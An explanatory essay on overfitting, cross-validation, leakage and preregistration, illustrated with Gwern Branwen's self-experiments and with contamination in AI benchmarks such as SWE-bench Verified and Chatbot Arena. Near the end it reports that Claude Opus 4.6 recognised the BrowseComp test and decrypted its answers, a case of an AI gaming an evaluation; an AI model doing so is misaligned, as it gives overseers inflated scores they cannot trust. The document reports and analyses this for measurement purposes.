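# Overfitting and held-out validation as a norm of data analysis

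## How models fit noise, and how held-out data shows it

Overfitting means fitting a model to the accidents of one dataset, so that it does worse on new data than on the data it was fitted to. It occurs wherever people look for patterns, from medical statistics to machine learning. The usual protection in all these fields is to test the pattern on held-out data, which is data that played no part in finding it. Many researchers treat this as a norm and give a finding little weight until it has passed such a test.

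Any dataset mixes signal with noise. The signal is whatever would reappear if someone collected the data again, and the noise is the rest, including measurement error, luck and the quirks of the participants. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, gives the example of 164 male doctors who took a cholesterol-lowering drug. Researchers recorded how much of the intended dose each man took and how far his cholesterol fell. The signal is the relation between dose and average fall, and the noise is the scatter of individual doctors around it. A gentle curve through the points may come close to that relation. A curve flexible enough to pass through nearly every point would fit these 164 doctors better, but most of its wiggles would not match the data from another 164.

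### What an extra parameter costs

For linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or its many-variable equivalent, the size of the effect is known exactly. Suppose the true relation has the form the model assumes (statisticians call such a model correctly specified). There are n data points and p fitted parameters, which are the numbers that the fitting procedure adjusts, such as a slope. The noise is independent from point to point and has variance s², its average squared size. A lecture slide by Abu-Mostafa gives the expected squared error per point:

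- on the training data, s²(1 − p/n);
- on fresh outcomes at the same inputs, s²(1 + p/n).

For the doctors, "fresh outcomes at the same inputs" would mean a new set of cholesterol readings at the same doses. The true line would have an average squared error of s² on both the training data and the fresh readings. The fitted line does better on the training data because least squares pulls it towards the noise in those points, which reduces the total squared error by an average of s² per parameter. The fresh readings have different noise, so the same adjustment increases their total squared error by an average of s² per parameter.

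With n = 20 and s² = 1, a model with two parameters has an expected error of 0.9 on the training data and 1.1 on fresh outcomes. Adding eight useless parameters, for ten in all, changes these errors to 0.5 and 1.5. An analyst who looked only at the training error would prefer the larger model, even though it predicts fresh outcomes worse. With twenty parameters, the training error is zero and the fresh error is 2. Even the two-parameter model overfits slightly, so overfitting is a matter of degree, and here the degree depends on the ratio p/n.

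Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, gives a more general result for squared error. The expected gap between training error and error on new outcomes is twice the average covariance between each outcome and the model's fitted value for it. The more a prediction changes with the outcome it was fitted to, the more training error understates the error on new outcomes. For the regression above, the gap is 2ps²/n, which is the difference between the two formulas. Analysts can't derive the gap mathematically for most modern models, so they have to measure it.

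### Splitting the data

An analyst with plenty of data divides it at random into three parts. The analyst fits the models to the training set, then uses the validation set to choose between versions, for instance between a curve with two bends and one with six. The held-out test set is used only once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version performs. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman suggest a typical division of half the data for training and a quarter for each of the other sets, and advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

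Holding out data is harder with a small dataset, because it leaves fewer points for fitting and a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. Efron randomly split 102 men, about half of them with prostate cancer, into two halves and used the activity of 6,033 genes to predict who had the disease. A random forest (many decision trees that vote) made one mistake on the 51 men in the test half. Over repeated random splits, it made between zero and seven mistakes, so a single split could have given an error rate anywhere from 0 to 14%.

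Cross-validation gets more out of scarce data by letting every point take a turn as test data. The common version is k-fold cross-validation, with k usually 5 or 10:

1. Divide the data at random into k parts of roughly equal size, called folds.
2. Put the first fold aside and fit the model to all the others.
3. Predict the outcomes in the first fold and record the errors.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds, starting the fitting from scratch every time.
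5. Combine the errors into one estimate, then fit the final model to all the data.

Cross-validation showed little overfitting in a decision tree built from Efron's records of 812 very sick newborns, although such trees have a reputation for overfitting. The tree, which predicted which babies would die, had an error rate of 17% on the data used to build it and 18% under 10-fold cross-validation.

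With 50 observations and k = 5 folds, each fit uses only 40 observations, so cross-validation tends to overstate the error if the method would still improve with more data. With 200 observations, this bias hardly matters. Setting k to the number of observations, so that each fold is a single point, nearly removes the bias, but it takes more computation and the estimate can be more variable. Cross-validation also describes the average performance of the fitting procedure over datasets of that size better than it describes the performance of the final model. Because each point is used for both fitting and testing, the k scores are not independent, and error bars calculated by assuming independence are too narrow.

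Random splitting fails when data points are related. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review, warns that if scans of one patient are in both the training and test sets, the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. Malik cites work on recognising people's activities from sensors, where measured performance fell from over 95% to about 78% once the researchers held out all the readings from certain people instead of random readings. Data in time order need a split by date for a similar reason. No split of one dataset can reveal distribution shift, a difference in kind between the test data and the data the model is used on.

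### Choosing is a form of fitting

An analyst who picks the model with the highest validation score needs a separate test set, because that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose twenty models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the analyst scores each on 1,000 independent questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score should be about 82.4%. Even though no model was trained on these questions, selecting the best score overstates that model's accuracy by about 2.4 points on average. On 1,000 new questions, its expected score is 80%.

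That figure assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. Real models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so luck raises or lowers their scores together and the gap is smaller. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves it, making the best score about 81.2%. Quadrupling the number of questions also halves the gap. Adding more candidates widens it, but slowly. The best of a hundred independent models would score about 83.2%.

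A test set used to choose between models becomes a validation set. *Predicting recovery following stroke*, a study that used a small set of brain images, compared several algorithms on one reserved dataset. It acknowledges this problem and notes that ideally a second reserved set would have measured the best algorithm's performance. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, uses such a second set. Contestants can watch their rank on a public leaderboard, but a private one, scored on different data, decides the prizes. Malik recounts how one contestant, Greg Park, kept submitting entries and climbed the public leaderboard while unknowingly falling on the private one.

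### Steps outside the loop

Cross-validation guards against overfitting only in the steps that the analyst repeats inside it. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate this with pure noise. They simulated 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 predictors unrelated to the classes, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. They picked the 100 predictors most correlated with the class labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validated a simple classifier built on those 100. The average cross-validated error over 50 simulations was 3%.

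The mistake was to pick the predictors using all the labels, including those in the fold set aside for testing. Among 5,000 columns of noise, some will correlate with 50 labels by chance, and the columns picked for that correlation line up with the labels in every fold. In random groups of 10 samples, the chosen predictors had an average correlation with the labels of about 0.28, when noise should average zero. This is called leakage, which means that information from the test data reached the model before the test. In AI benchmarks, it often takes the form of contamination, where the test questions were in the training data. Picking the predictors afresh for each fold, using only the other folds, prevents the leakage, and the correlations then average about zero.

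Real studies have made the same mistake. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 re-examination by Ambroise and McLachlan of gene studies with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. Selecting genes outside the cross-validation loop gave cross-validated error rates close to zero, while samples held out from the start gave rates 15 to 20% higher. In one dataset the error stayed at zero even after the labels were scrambled. The textbook allows screening on the full data if the screening ignores the labels, for example by keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most, but *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) challenges that exception. Repeating the screening inside the loop takes only extra computing time, so there is seldom much reason to rely on the exception.

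A subtler version of this problem occurs without faulty code, when an analyst runs a proper cross-validation, dislikes the score, changes a setting and runs it again. Powell, Hosseini and colleagues, in *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, call this over-hyping, after "hyperparameters", the settings that shape an analysis but are set outside the fitting. They took recordings of electrical brain activity from 24 people and shuffled the labels so that there was no real pattern to find. In each of 1,000 runs, they tried 40 classifier configurations on half the people, using 5-fold cross-validation, then scored the best one on the other half, which they call the lock box. They scored classifiers by AUC, the chance of ranking a random case from one class above a random case from the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. The chosen configurations had a median AUC of 0.515 on the data used to choose them and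 0.4997 on the lock box.

That small effect came from a single round of choosing, and a longer search overfit much more. In a second experiment, Powell and colleagues let an algorithm adjust the weights on 64 frequency bands over 400 generations, keeping whatever raised the cross-validated score. All 16 repetitions gave a statistically significant result on the shuffled data. In the lock box, one of the 16 was significant, which is about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

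Readers of a published paper can rarely detect this kind of overfitting, because the paper seldom reports the settings that were tried and abandoned. It would be caught by a lock box, which is data set aside and used only once, or by nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop makes all the choices and the model is scored on an outer fold that played no part in them. Powell and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation when a program does all the tuning and a lock box when people do some of it by hand. If the analysis plan already exists, they prefer preregistration, which means recording the plan with a date before seeing the data.

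### Very large models that fit perfectly

Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, although the regression formula seems to imply that a model with as many parameters as data points is hopeless and that one with more must be worse. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data may fall, rise towards the point where a perfect fit first becomes possible, and then fall again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports part of the pattern in networks with between 2 and 10,000 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. After the training error had become negligible, the test error kept falling as the networks grew.

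*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) offers an explanation that also covers plain linear models. The formula above stops applying once p exceeds n. Infinitely many parameter settings then fit the training data perfectly, so training error can't distinguish between them, and the outcome depends on which ones the training procedure tends to find. A procedure that favours small coefficients spreads the fit thinly over many parameters, and the resulting model can behave like a much simpler one.

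A larger model is not always better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, in the linear case, a model whose parameter count grows without limit ends up no better than one that has learned nothing. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity, and that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. On Efron's prostate data, boosting, a method that adds small trees one at a time, reached zero training error at step 86. Its test error improved for a while after that, but was lower at step 200 than at the final step, 400. Neither the parameter count nor the perfect fit would have been enough to choose when to stop. That choice would require the error on a validation set, with a separate test set to measure the result.

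### When a bad held-out score is not overfitting

Held-out scores can also suggest overfitting where little is expected. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, examined a psychology paper that had re-analysed one simple experiment run in 15 laboratories. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 9, and the model predicted it only from which of two conditions they were in. The median R², which in ordinary regression is the share of the variation that the model explains, was .051 in the ordinary analysis and −.128 under 10-fold cross-validation. The paper blamed overfitting, but that would be odd in a model with two parameters. With about 100 people in the training folds, its squared errors should be only about 4% higher on fresh outcomes than on the training data.

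Simmons traced the negative numbers to the definition of the score. Cross-validated R² is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of a baseline that always predicts the test fold's mean. That mean is calculated from the answers the model has to predict, which gives the baseline a large advantage in a tiny fold. In the worst laboratory, with 113 participants, one fold held 11 people who had nearly all answered 9. Their mean was 8.73, compared with 6.91 in the training data, and the fold's R² was −8.077, although the fitted model was almost the same as in a fold that scored .019. Switching from ten folds to three raised that laboratory's R² from −.881 to .027, even though each model was trained on less data.

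A direct test for overfitting compares prediction errors inside and outside the training data. Simmons found them nearly identical in all 15 samples, with the largest gap in average absolute error only .06 points on the 9-point scale. Simmons accepts the paper's broader point that ordinary R² tends to be optimistic, and these 15 results have another reason to be optimistic, since they were selected from 36 laboratories for reaching statistical significance. That selection used each sample's full data, including the held-out observations, so cross-validation within the chosen samples cannot correct for it.

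## Testing a finding from your own data: Gwern Branwen's self-experiments

People who track their own sleep, mood or work seldom have enough records to set half of them aside as a test set, but they can usually collect more. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on statistics and AI, spent several years testing supplements and habits on himself and publishing the data and code. At least twice, a pattern that looked promising in old records vanished or reversed in new ones. At their most careful, his experiments follow these steps:

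1. Notice a pattern, such as better moods on days with a supplement.
2. Turn it into a prediction about a particular measure, including the direction of the change.
3. Choose how many days to collect, so that the experiment has a good chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Statisticians call this chance the power of the experiment.
4. Write down the analysis, including which measures count.
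5. Collect new data, letting chance decide which days get the treatment (randomisation) and hiding the choice until afterwards (blinding).
6. Run the planned analysis and report the result, whichever way it comes out.

A person can do the blinding alone. In *LSD microdosing RCT*, a trial of doses too small to cause hallucinations, Branwen put diluted LSD in one opaque container and plain water in another. He drank from one, chosen at random, and three days later from the other. He checked the mark that told them apart only after both three-day blocks.

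### Writing the plan down first

An analyst who picks the measure after seeing the results is fitting the data, much like one who reports the best of twenty models. Preregistration guards against this by fixing the measure before the results are seen. Interest in it grew after the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that appeared to show people sensing the future. *Study preregistration* says that critics attributed his results to practices such as inventing hypotheses after the fact, running many analyses and selecting data, and that they said much of mainstream psychology used similar methods.

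A registered report adds a commitment from the journal. According to an editorial in *Neurobiology of Language*, researchers first submit only an introduction, the methods and the planned analyses. If these pass review, the journal promises to publish the results however they turn out, and the researchers then run the experiment.

Registered reports confirm their hypotheses far less often than ordinary papers do. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 44% of registered reports in psychology and 96% of ordinary papers. Two other teams looked at preregistered studies more broadly, including some registered reports, and found smaller gaps: 64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%.

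The gap of 52 points probably overstates the effect of a written plan alone. The journal's promise also leads researchers to publish null results that would otherwise go unpublished, which may be why the gaps are smaller when the sample includes ordinary preregistrations. Researchers also choose the format themselves, and they might choose it for their riskier ideas. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study that provides a little evidence against that last explanation. In the study, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers, and scored the registered reports higher on rigour and about the same on novelty.

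Branwen's LSD trial had a written plan, though he mentions no public registration. He calls the analysis "pre-specified", but readers have to take the plan's date largely on trust. He also involved an outsider, the psychologist James Fadiman, who had popularised microdosing. Fadiman saw the design beforehand and did not object. After collecting the data but before analysing the effects, Branwen asked him what he expected and how he would explain a null result. Fadiman expected a benefit, and suggested that a null result might mean the dose was too low or the measures too crude.

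To test the blinding, Branwen also estimated the probability that he had just been taking LSD at the end of each block, and logged it on PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions. His 20 guesses scored only slightly better than answering 50% every time, so the blinding seems to have worked.

Branwen's daily rating of his mood and productivity, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.14 points lower in the LSD microdosing blocks (p = 0.27, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 27% of the time if LSD did nothing). He had planned to test only for an improvement, so the two-sided p-value he reported departs from his plan, but a lower rating could not have shown an improvement under either test.

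One of the seven measures, how rested Branwen felt in the morning, did look good (p = 0.011). With seven tests, the usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, so he did not count it. Seven independent tests of a useless treatment would produce at least one p-value that low about 7% of the time. Someone who had not fixed the list of measures in advance could easily have presented the morning result as the finding.

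One person's result is weak evidence about anyone else, so checking whether it generalizes requires data from other people. New Atlas reports that a later trial led by Imperial College London, in which participants blinded themselves, also found little difference between microdoses and placebo.

### Magnesium: a benefit that became a harm

Branwen's magnesium finding came from a randomised, blinded test of another supplement, Noopept. He took magnesium l-threonate on some of the same days, without randomising or blinding it. According to *Magnesium Self-Experiments*, his mood and productivity rating was about 0.27 points higher with the magnesium. He decided to test magnesium properly, but used magnesium citrate because l-threonate was expensive and too bulky for capsules. The new experiment therefore tested the general idea that magnesium helped him, and was only an approximate replication.

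Branwen also used the 0.27 to choose the sample size. A standard formula gave 51 pairs of days for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. He expected the true effect to be smaller, because the correlation came from data that were neither randomised nor blinded, so he roughly doubled the total to 200 days. Simulations based on the Noopept data then put the power at 71%, still assuming that the 0.27 was right. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if the true effect were half as large, he would need about four times as many days for the same power.

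From August 2013 to May 2014, Branwen took magnesium and placebo in paired blocks of about a week each, randomizing the order within each pair. Over 208 days, the ratings were lower on magnesium by an average of 0.25 points across his two dose levels (p = 0.0002). This effect was almost the same size as the original correlation but in the opposite direction. The p-value treats every day as independent, although he assigned the magnesium in only about 30 blocks and neighbouring days tend to be alike, so it somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

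Branwen first suspected that he had swapped the pills, but an earlier mistake ruled that out. He had filled some placebo capsules with rice, and twice had to restart because he recognised them. Those capsules had been in the jar he thought held the placebo.

He then plotted the ratings by date. They seemed to jump when he started taking magnesium and then sink, especially on magnesium days. He also found that he had misread a label. He had taken about 130 mg of elemental magnesium a day in 2013 and about 800 mg, twice the recommended intake, with a new product in 2014. He inferred that magnesium helped him a good deal and that he had overdosed.

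Branwen checked for a time trend with a stepwise search, in which a program starts with many possible terms and drops those that add little to the fit. The search kept a term for magnesium, a term for the date and an interaction between them, which measures whether the effect of magnesium changed over time. The interaction was negative (p = 0.074), as expected if the overdose explanation was right.

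Branwen could not test that story on the first dataset, because that was where he got it. He saw the decline in the plot before he fitted models that included one, and he tried several ways of coding the dose. The p-value of 0.074 is not adjusted for either. Holding out part of the data at that stage would not have helped, because he had already looked at all of it.

Branwen randomized which weeks had magnesium, but all the low-dose weeks came in 2013 and all the high-dose weeks in 2014, so worse results in the later magnesium weeks could come from either a slow build-up in the body or the larger daily dose. The experiment was also far too small to pin down such a trend. Branwen later told the writer Elizabeth van Nostrand (2026), in *Self-experiment risk-taking interview*, about the statistician Andrew Gelman's rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes something like 16 times as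 much data as detecting a main effect. For a 200-day experiment, that would mean nearly nine years of data.

Branwen treated the overdose idea as a guess and ran a second experiment from August 2014 to November 2016. He cut the planned dose to an average of about 78 mg a day and lengthened the blocks to about four weeks so that any build-up would show. If magnesium helped at a sensible dose, his ratings should have risen, by 0.5 to 0.6 points on his optimistic estimates. Over 711 days, they were 0.07 points lower on magnesium, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to +0.02. That interval is hard to reconcile with a large benefit at this dose.

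It is less clear whether the second experiment confirmed the harm. Two ordinary tests gave p-values of 0.11 and 0.13. A Bayesian model put the probability of harm at 95%, which is nearly the same result despite sounding much stronger, because a two-sided p-value of 0.11 becomes about 0.06 if one counts only the harmful direction. Branwen considered the original finding confirmed and pointed out that the harm per milligram was similar in both experiments. The second experiment by itself is moderate evidence of harm. Pooling the two experiments made harm look almost certain, but the pooled analysis reuses the 208 days that first suggested it.

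Branwen then looked for the build-up in the second dataset, which he called an attempt to "torture the data". He modelled how fast the body clears magnesium, tried half-lives from 1 to 64 days and lags of up to a week, and found nothing convincing. He also tried XGBoost, a boosting program. Its typical error on the training data fell to 0.39 points after 20 rounds, but only because it had fitted chance variation in his ratings on particular days. Under cross-validation, its error never got below 0.66, while predicting his average rating every day would have given an error of about 0.64.

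He still had another possible explanation, that magnesium had upset his electrolyte balance. This might also explain the harm he had found in an earlier potassium experiment. Testing it would take a third experiment.

### Why the lamp needed a coin

To test the infrared lamp, Branwen needed a randomised experiment, not just fresh data. An early forum post, *LLLT*, reported "positive results" from shining near-infrared LED light at the head, known as low-level laser therapy. Branwen told van Nostrand that a year of records had shown a strong correlation between the light and good days, and that he expected a randomised experiment to be a formality. When he flipped a coin to decide whether to use the light, the effect went to zero. He was recalling this more than ten years later, but his newsletter at the time, *March 2015 News* (2015), also reports no effect and calls the earlier correlations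 "grossly overestimated".

The likely explanation is confounding, meaning that a third factor or reverse causation produced the correlation. Branwen suspects that productive days led him to do things such as using the lamp. Suppose the lamp has no effect. Half his days are good, with a rating of 4, and half are ordinary, with a rating of 3. If he uses the lamp on 80% of good days and 20% of ordinary ones, days with the lamp will average 3.8 and days without it 3.2.

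The gap of 0.6 would appear in both halves of a random split, and in next year's records too if his habits stayed the same. A model fitted to the first half would therefore pass a held-out test on the second, and it would be useful for guessing his mood from whether the lamp was on. But it would be wrong about the effect of switching the lamp on. If he flips a coin to decide whether to use the lamp, good and ordinary days are equally likely to get the light, and his average mood is 3.5 both with and without it.

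Randomisation does not prevent overfitting, as the search for a magnesium trend showed, or remove the effect of expectations. Branwen said he had often felt sure a substance was working, only to find he had taken the placebo that day, and that knowing about placebo effects did not make him immune to them. He could not blind the lamp experiment, but hope would normally push the ratings up, so the lack of blinding is a poor explanation for finding no effect.

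### Forecasting which Google products would close

Nobody outside Google can randomise which products it closes. For *Predicting Google closures*, Branwen gathered data on 350 products launched before the end of March 2013. Google had closed 123 of them or announced that it would. He also published forecasts, which could be tested only by waiting to see which products Google closed.

In one of his first attempts, a random forest predicted closures with an error rate of about 2% because of leakage: he had left each product's end date among the predictors. The forest's eight mistakes were products whose closure Google had announced for a later date. Its built-in check, which tests each tree on products left out of that tree's training data, did not reveal the problem because those products had end dates too. Branwen also worried about a subtler leak. In April 2013 he had counted the web pages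 mentioning each product, and a closure can itself generate publicity. He kept one adjusted version of the count but was not sure it was free of leakage.

He compared the forecasts of a random survival forest, which also accounts for how long products last, with those of a simpler Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the risk of closure. The forest classified 78% of the products correctly and the Cox model 72%. Predicting that every product survived would have been correct for 65%.

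Branwen checked both the Cox model and the forest with the bootstrap. He drew a new sample of 350 products from the original 350, allowing repeats, fitted each model to the new sample and measured its accuracy on the full original data. After 200 repetitions, the Cox model scored 68 to 73% and the forest 57 to 64%, so he chose the Cox model. A bootstrap sample contains on average 63% of the original products, so the test was not a clean hold-out, and each model was scored partly on products it had been fitted to.

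Branwen wondered whether the forest had overfitted or his code had a bug, and the overlap makes a bug more likely. If the forest still got 78% right on products it had trained on, it would have to get only about 30% right on the others to average 60%. Overfitting can make a model no better than guessing, but it should not make it that much worse than guessing.

Branwen then used the Cox model to estimate five-year survival probabilities for 15 products and listed his own guesses alongside them. By March 2018, 14 of the 15 had survived. The exception was Project Glass, Google's smart glasses, which had the lowest estimated probability of survival, at 37%. Because only one product had closed, a random ranking would have had a 1 in 15 chance of placing it last. Google+ counts as a survivor, although Google announced seven months later that it would close the consumer version.

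Branwen recorded the outcomes but did not score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for closure). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The model's score works out at 0.083 and Branwen's at 0.074. Giving all 15 products a 100% chance of survival would have scored 0.067, but that forecast is chosen with hindsight. The model underestimated survival in this group. Its probabilities implied about 11.4 survivors, and it gave Google Docs only 63% and Calendar 66%, figures Branwen had called absurd at the time.

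These forecasts were made before the outcomes existed, so information about the outcomes could not have leaked into them. But the test was small, with 15 products and one closure, and Branwen had picked mostly products that interested him, many of them central to Google's business. The result is little evidence about the obscure products that made up much of the data.

### When a rigorous test is not worth running

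For a personal decision, gathering more evidence is worthwhile only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Before an experiment, Branwen sometimes estimates the value of information, which is the expected gain from a better decision minus the cost of the experiment. For LSD, he valued a lifetime of successful microdosing at $3,751 and gave it a 50% chance of working. The experiment would have a 20 to 80% chance of detecting the effect, depending on its size. It would cost about $80 in money and time, plus $700 for a small risk of prosecution. With a 20% chance of detection, the value of information is 0.2 × 0.5 × $3,751 − $780, a loss of about $405, while an 80% chance gives a gain of about $720.

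Several of these inputs are guesses, and Branwen told van Nostrand that such calculations are always incomplete and mainly useful for forcing people to ask hard questions. One is whether any result would change what he does. He judged the second magnesium result worthless for his own decision, because he would not have taken magnesium anyway. He ran another experiment out of curiosity and found that taking vitamin D in the evening harmed his sleep, but he could have switched to mornings without any data because the change had no downside.

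By the February 2026 interview, Branwen had not run an experiment for years, mostly because he had lost faith in the measurements. He kept getting null results for things he was fairly sure had an effect, and he had stopped trusting his self-ratings. On his most productive days he might work on one project from morning to night, skip the gym and go to bed late. Judged by measures such as exercise and bedtime, those days would look bad, and a treatment that produced more of them would look harmful. Collecting more data, randomizing by coin flip and using a placebo would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong.

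Branwen has sketched a statistical model in which a hidden quantity can rise while most recorded measures fall. He had tried it only in a toy simulation, and said that rapid AI progress kept distracting him from going further.

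## Judging an AI benchmark score: is the test still unseen?

In a well-known AI story, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the version told by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was unsure whether it was true, the researchers trained the network on 100 photographs, and it then classified another 100 from the same batch without a mistake. It did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

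Branwen looked for the source of the story and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened. The many versions he collected disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and how the mistake was discovered, and none can be traced to an original report. The story probably grew out of a talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested there that a tank-detecting network might only be distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

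Branwen also points out that versions of the tank story describe different failures. In some, the network fails on photographs held back from the original batch, which is overfitting. In others, including Yudkowsky's, it passes that test but fails on photographs from elsewhere. Branwen calls this dataset bias, or distribution shift, and considers it "real but exaggerated" by the story.

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and both failures can make its scores misleading. The scores can also mislead because many benchmarks, unlike the army's photographs, are on the public web, where developers collect training data.

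### Were the questions in the training data?

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability in AI models. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. The projects and the human fixes are public, so contamination is hard to avoid.

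OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. All three reproduced the human-written fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. Google's model once did so when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but no count of memorised tasks, so the experiment shows that contamination occurred but not how many points it added.

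Further evidence came from tasks that a model should fail. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly because the hidden tests checked for something missing from the description. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named exactly "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model that had never seen the benchmark could score at most 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

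The research group Epoch AI still runs the benchmark, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer traces of contamination and no repair that a model had memorised in full. It has since withdrawn that advice too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken.

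Human engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, so a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks must have passed broken ones amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete repairs, but the engineers named that as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Good guesses or contamination could account for the rest.

A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test, which filtering the training data does not prevent. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, have leaked into papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

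### How many versions did the developer try?

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, has no fixed questions to memorise. Visitors type whatever they like, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A developer can still inflate a model's rating by testing many versions and publishing only the best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that the site had let a few companies test versions in private and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, keeping the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the rating. On this kind of scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

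Part of such a gain is luck, just as the top score among twenty equally good models would be high by luck. Part may be real, because versions differ in quality and the company can release the better one. A second round of voting on the chosen version alone would separate the two. Readers should also check that the company released the version that earned the published score, since the site did not guarantee this.

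Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the visitors' questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To measure the data's effect, they trained models with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way gets better at answering the questions the site's visitors ask, which may not be what a particular user needs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the site and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared unusually rarely.

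### Does a fresh test from the same source give the same score?

Researchers worried about test-set reuse well before language models. By 2019 they had been comparing image classifiers on the same two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years, often tuning the classifiers directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each collection from the original sources, following the original instructions for choosing and labelling photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model on the old test went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

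On CIFAR-10, the later models lost the least accuracy. The newest fell by 2.9 points, and an old method that predated modern networks fell by 12.5. If test-set reuse, the obvious explanation, had caused the drops, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either collection. The drops were also too large to plausibly be chance, because a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point.

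Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder to classify than the originals. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest photographs they had collected. Their argument is stronger against an effect of reuse that grows over time than against a constant one, which would lower every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Either way, a model can score ten points lower on even a careful copy of a test, so its rank is more trustworthy than its score.

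Kaggle's contests offer a cleaner comparison because they have public and private leaderboards. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two sets of scores in 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Greg Park's fall on the private leaderboard therefore seems to have been unusual. One likely reason for the limited overfitting is that competing models make many of the same mistakes.

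A language model may have trained on the test answers, which Kaggle contestants normally never see. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of this on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised them. The best models of the time showed little sign of a drop, and even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems.

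### Does a test from a different source?

Testing the network in the tank story on more photographs from the same cloudy and sunny days would not have revealed its error. Something similar did happen to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose account Branwen quotes. His students photographed 54 classes of insect, one class at a time. The specimens were in alcohol, where different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles. Photographing the insects in random order would have prevented this.

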